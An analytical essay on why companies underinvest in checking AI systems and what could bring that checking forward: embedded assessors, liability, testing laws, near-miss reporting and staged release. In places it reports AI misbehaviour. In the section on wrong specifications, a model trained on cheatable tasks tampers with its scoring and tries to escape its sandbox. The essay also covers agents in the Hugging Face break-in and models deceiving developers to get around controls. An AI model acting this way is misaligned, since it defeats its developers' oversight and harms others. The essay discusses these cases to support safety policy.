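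The known damage from all these incidents was small compared with the Boeing and CrowdStrike disasters. They were closer to near misses, which people often treat as successes. But from late July, both AI companies treated them as warnings, so their response was stronger than we would expect from the research on near misses.

### Checking before an incident

Some of Anthropic's most expensive checking didn't follow a publicly known failure:

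| When | Company | What it gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Three days of training | Signs that a model was learning to cheat |
| April | Anthropic | A month of changes to training tasks, and most work on new features | Faulty training tasks and growing security risks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Two weeks of training | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Anthropic | Several weeks of its riskier training | The incidents reported in July and August |
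| November to January | Anthropic | At least six weeks before training its next model | No incident, according to its chief executive |

The last row is the clearest counterexample. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that it was acting "proactively" rather than in response to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

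The delay still came after a summer of incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes a pseudonymous AI commentator who responded to the earlier pauses by saying that next time companies should act before something goes wrong. Amodei said that no specific new incident caused the delay, but the earlier ones may have changed the company's view of the risk.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps doing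 it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The figure of two or three days measures how much the delay slows AI down. Anthropic still gets at least six weeks to work on security and alignment before training begins. If the delay really sets it back only a few days, checking slows development less than developers usually suggest. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the gap might be a normal break between training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they don't know what Anthropic had planned.

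Competition seems to affect these decisions. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said such a promise made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

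Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also encourage good safety practices. Many researchers choose an employer partly for its safety practices, so a company that adopts a good one can hire staff away from its rivals until they copy it. The basic model leaves out this private return on checking. But developers get this return only from practices that job candidates can see, and few candidates could have known how Anthropic monitored its partners' tests.

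### Who reviews AI-written code?

In January 2026 Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 programmers. Of these, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits from such worries, and programmers may overstate how careful they are.

In a 2025 experiment, METR directly measured how 16 experienced open-source programmers used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But they were working on projects they knew well, and newer tools write far more code at a time. Murray reports that AI now produces more code than people can review line by line, and that the code often ships without such review.

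A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services resembles the earlier cases. Engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a live system, and a service that customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon blamed badly set permissions rather than the AI, and afterwards made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. As at Knight, the missing check was a second person's review, which costs a company very little.

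### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Catalini and colleagues argue that people's capacity to verify AI's work has replaced intelligence as the main limit on what society gains from AI. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". The supply of good checkers may also shrink because AI is taking over the junior jobs where people used to learn the work.

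Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 partly supports this. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each task its software flagged. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's staff had the important facts on 27 June but let the test continue. More reviewers would not necessarily have prevented either mistake.

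Even if the time per check is fixed, software can reduce the number of checks that need a person. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a program each day, ten of them harmful, and a person needs half an hour to review each change. Reviewing everything takes 500 hours. If software flags nine of the harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones, people have only about 29 to review, which takes less than 15 hours. However, one harmful change a day goes unreviewed.

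Machine checking can be expensive too. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. Reading the messages and files alone, at 30 seconds each, would have taken one person nearly 600 hours. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have cost more than $140 billion, so that search must have been far less thorough.

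### When the specification is wrong

Human checking is no longer much of a bottleneck for formal proofs, because a computer can do most of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A person needs to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem, and a computer can check the rest, however long the proof is.

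Some software has requirements that are nearly as exact. Knight's router should never have sent orders for more shares than its customers wanted, and trying to prove this property would have exposed the fault in Power Peg. But a proof that MCAS met its specification would not have made the 737 MAX safe, because Boeing had specified a system that relied on one sensor at a time.

AI models have a similar problem. In training, the program that scores a task acts as the specification, so a model can satisfy it by cheating. To test the consequences, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other companies and tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Checking that the model scored well would not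 have revealed the problem, because training on those scores had taught it to cheat.

Faulty tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to a model. This check is validation rather than verification, and METR notes that it isn't always easy.

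### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a "tempting shortcut", because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. The table shows how much shared blind spots matter when a system makes 1,000 mistakes, assuming each AI checker misses 10% of those it is able to recognise. In the last column, 5% of the mistakes are ones that no checker of that kind can recognise.

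| Number of checkers | Mistakes missed if checkers err independently | Mistakes missed if checkers share a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 145 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 51 |

If the checkers share a blind spot, the number can't fall below 50, however many checkers the firm adds. Their agreement may also make the firm more confident.

METR ran into a similar problem in its investigation. It had to rely on what it calls "often-unreliable" AI agents, and mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. One agent described an act of deception without making clear that it was malicious. When METR asked a second agent to review the episode, the second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that either agent did this on purpose, but the second opinion, from a similar model, made the account less accurate.

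A different kind of checker can help even if it is less accurate. In the last column of the table, adding a third similar checker lowers the number of missed mistakes from 60 to 51. A checker that misses 30% of all mistakes but doesn't share the others' blind spot would lower it to 18.

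## What could bring the checking of AI forward, before release?

Outside assessors can notice mistakes that a developer's own staff and models share, and give customers and regulators assurance. But a developer that picks and pays its own assessor may get a flattering report. Other measures make failures more expensive for the firm, require every firm to check its systems, or limit how far a failure can spread.

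### Auditors who don't depend on their clients

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban one who filed false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the readings cost to take, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

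The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 such plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

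Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors at the other plants were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the plants that didn't pay them. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

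The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat visits look like good value, though. A team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a separate 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that invented a reading at all 15 would have about a 96% chance of at least one of them being revisited.

The lesson may not fully apply to AI. A second agency can measure the same chimney's emissions a week later, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. The plants also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them.

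### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside testers have usually examined AI systems shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend letting independent assessors work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site. In the first trial of this approach at an AI developer, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If that employee costs $500,000 a year, the three weeks cost about $29,000.

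In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised assessors employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of the four is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe quite different terms:

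| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records |
| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes its findings, except those on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories of sensitive information | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

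Transluce will also give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's warning might therefore stay private, but Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

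Two METR publications from November show what such terms mean in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe the gaps, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

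In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that disagreement.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic in the November review, which partly answers this criticism. But that disagreement did Anthropic little harm, and nobody knows what would happen if METR said that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release.

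The current agreements copy only part of the Gujarat reform. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR can still lose that access by being critical. The companies also choose their assessors, and no independent agency repeats a sample of the work.

Anthropic does pay another assessor, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A levy of 0.1% on $65 billion of annual revenue, the level Anthropic was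 heading for in the summer, would raise $65 million a year, enough for 130 assessors at $500,000 each. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for assessors by 15 December.

Charnock and colleagues propose letting developers redact only narrowly defined information, having assessors report at least every quarter, and sending serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. Involving the government matters most if a company is unwilling to act, because a board faces no immediate penalty for ignoring a private warning unless a regulator can impose one.

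### Liability

Liability raises ϑ, the share of the loss that a firm bears. The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases this share for software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a product must show that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Developers can't exclude this liability by contract, and they remain responsible for faults that their later updates introduce.

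The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, but not a company's lost business. A passenger injured by faulty flight software could claim under it, but an airline whose computers crashed in an outage like CrowdStrike's could not.

Liability can discourage firms from looking for problems, because an internal warning can become evidence in court. The directive partly reduces this incentive. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. Many countries will let a developer avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, but this defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the developer knew, so a developer can't qualify for it by choosing not to test. A developer that tests but keeps poor records may still be harder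 to sue.

Liability also does nothing about losses larger than the firm can pay. Some evidence from fuel tanks suggests that compulsory capital or insurance can help. American owners of underground tanks must show that they can pay for leaks. In Michigan, a state fund met this requirement for them until it closed to new claims in 1995. Owners then had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%.

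Owners had cover both before and after the switch, so the improvement probably came from pricing cover by risk rather than from making it compulsory. The risk from a tank is also much easier to price than the risk from an AI model, because there are hundreds of thousands of tanks and an insurer can ask how old a tank is and whether it has a leak detector.

Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance and a rule that makes one party liable for an accident regardless of fault, so victims would not have to work out whether the developer or the deployer was to blame. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that it alone owns.

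In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy, in which courts would award extra damages when a small failure shows that a developer was risking a disaster too large to pay for. In the running example, one in ten serious faults causes the $400 million loss, and a firm worth $100 million can't pay $300 million of it. If the firm had to pay an extra $33 million for each of the nine faults that do little harm, its expected costs would rise by $6 million a year. The $3 million check, which halves the number of faults, would then save the firm $4 million a year instead of $1 million, so the firm would buy it.

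American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm, so larger awards would probably need new legislation. They would also give firms a strong reason to hide small failures.

### Laws that require testing or disclosure

When a law requires every competitor to check its AI systems, no firm gains customers by skipping the checks. The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to describe and report on their checks rather than pass a particular test.

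| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest developers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, summarise risk assessments at release, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
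| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. With sales of $65 billion a year, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes, while 3% of its sales would be nearly $2 billion. A developer that broke California's law might still suffer much more from the publicity, or from a lawsuit in which the violation was evidence of carelessness.

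Illinois has gone further than California on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company picks the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for qualified outside evaluators.

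The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. Companies and regulators had complained that the technical standards weren't ready. The delay allows time to write better standards, but organisations that use these systems have less reason to check them in the meantime.

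Disclosure helps only if somebody reacts to it, and the evidence that people do is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. A well-known study found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no clear effect. They attributed the earlier result largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions in the region before the grades appeared. A 200-page safety report is harder to act on than a letter grade, because few customers can judge it.

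In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stricter law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and assessors inside each company, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

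David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes leading firms shaping an industry's rules to suit themselves, for example by making it expensive for new competitors to enter. The concern is reasonable, because if compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a firm with $100 million in sales but only 0.015% of Anthropic's.

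A revenue threshold would remove most of that burden from small firms, and California's law already has one of $500 million. The waiting period would mainly restrict the company with the strongest model, so it would be a poor way for a leading firm to protect its lead. Anthropic could still benefit if Congress wrote the company's existing practices into law and rivals had to change theirs. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by specifying what a test must show rather than which company's method to use.

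A national law also can't bind developers in other countries. If American companies wait 90 days and Chinese ones don't, some of the pressure to race remains. The wait matters less if the American lead is longer than 90 days, or if companies can use the time for work that would have delayed them later anyway.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

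The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually impose no penalty, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

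It's hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons. Reports are also voluntary, so a rise in reports of one problem may only mean that more pilots have heard about it. But the system warns firms about failures that other firms narrowly avoided, which a firm on its own wouldn't hear about.

AI developers could use such warnings. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May 2026, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A confidential report in May might have prompted that search two months earlier.

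Existing AI laws cover few near misses. California's law lists four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a sandbox without deceiving or injuring anyone might not count.

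Companies may object that reports would expose trade secrets or help people sue them. One possible answer, based on NASA's approach, is to send reports to a body that can't punish anyone, have it remove identifying details, and give no protection when real harm occurs. Removing those details is harder in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with thousands of airline crews, and a description of an unusual model could easily identify the company. Reports might therefore have to go only to other developers' security teams, and the public would learn less.

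Such a scheme would also conflict with Weil's proposal to charge firms heavily for small failures. A government could protect firms that promptly report near misses and charge only those that hide them, but it would first have to find the hidden near misses. Assessors working inside the companies could help.

### Staged release and automatic stops

Staged releases and automatic stops suit a firm that misjudges risk, because they limit even losses that nobody predicted. They would have limited the losses at Knight and CrowdStrike.

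In another example, from medicine, researchers at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers in March 2006, about ten minutes apart. The first serious symptoms appeared roughly an hour after the first dose, when all six had received the drug. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after the first volunteer, they would have harmed one person instead of six. After this disaster, European guidance recommended staggering the first doses of such drugs.

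AI developers already stage some releases, as Anthropic did when it first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A small first stage can catch common failures but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. If 10,000 people test it and have ten conversations each, there is about a 10% chance that any of them will see the problem. After a full release, with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. The developer therefore also needs a way to stop the system quickly after full release.

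A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't take them back. Any staged release therefore has to happen before publication, for example by first letting outsiders use the model through the developer's computers.

The Hugging Face break-in revealed a larger weakness, because the agents did their damage before any public release. But a developer can also expand its internal use of a model in stages. It could start with a few closely watched agents that have no internet access, then add agents and permissions only if monitors find nothing wrong. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model for research on AI capabilities is a simple version of this, and Amodei's proposed law would require a longer wait.

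Automatic stops also interrupt useful work. Suppose a monitor raises 100 false alarms a day and each one halts an agent for half an hour. That wastes 50 hours of agent time, which matters little if the agents are writing routine code. It would be very expensive if every alarm halted a training run that used thousands of chips. A developer could have the most serious alerts stop everything and let minor ones stop only the agent concerned. Staff will still be tempted to raise the threshold after a few disruptive false alarms, so someone outside the team should have to approve the change.

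### What these measures leave out

None of the five measures funds checking that mainly benefits other firms. A developer that invents a better test for deception helps its competitors, and the volunteers who maintain open-source code need money rather than the threat of a lawsuit. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat the tools and data needed for verification as public goods, as they do basic research.

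The measures also do little about managers who collect their rewards long before a failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain made banks hold back part of their senior managers' bonuses for several years, so that a bank could cancel that part if hidden losses emerged. The AI laws described above contain no similar rule.

| Cause of underinvestment | Most relevant measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
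| Other people bear the loss | Liability | The EU directive excludes companies' lost business |
| The firm can't pay for a disaster | Compulsory capital or insurance | Losses above the required amount |
| Outsiders can't see the checking | Outside assessment and disclosure laws | Companies choose the assessors and can redact evidence |
| Rivals gain if a firm stops to check | Testing laws that bind all competitors | Developers in other countries |
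| Managers see too few failures to learn from | Near-miss reporting | Disasters that come without a near miss |
| Managers misjudge how bad a failure could be | Staged release and automatic stops | Harm that nobody can reverse |
| A check might reveal something expensive | Assessors whom the company doesn't choose | No such arrangement among the current agreements |
| Other firms get much of the benefit | None of the five | Needs public or pooled funding |
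| Managers are rewarded before the failure | None of the five | Needs changes to how firms pay managers |
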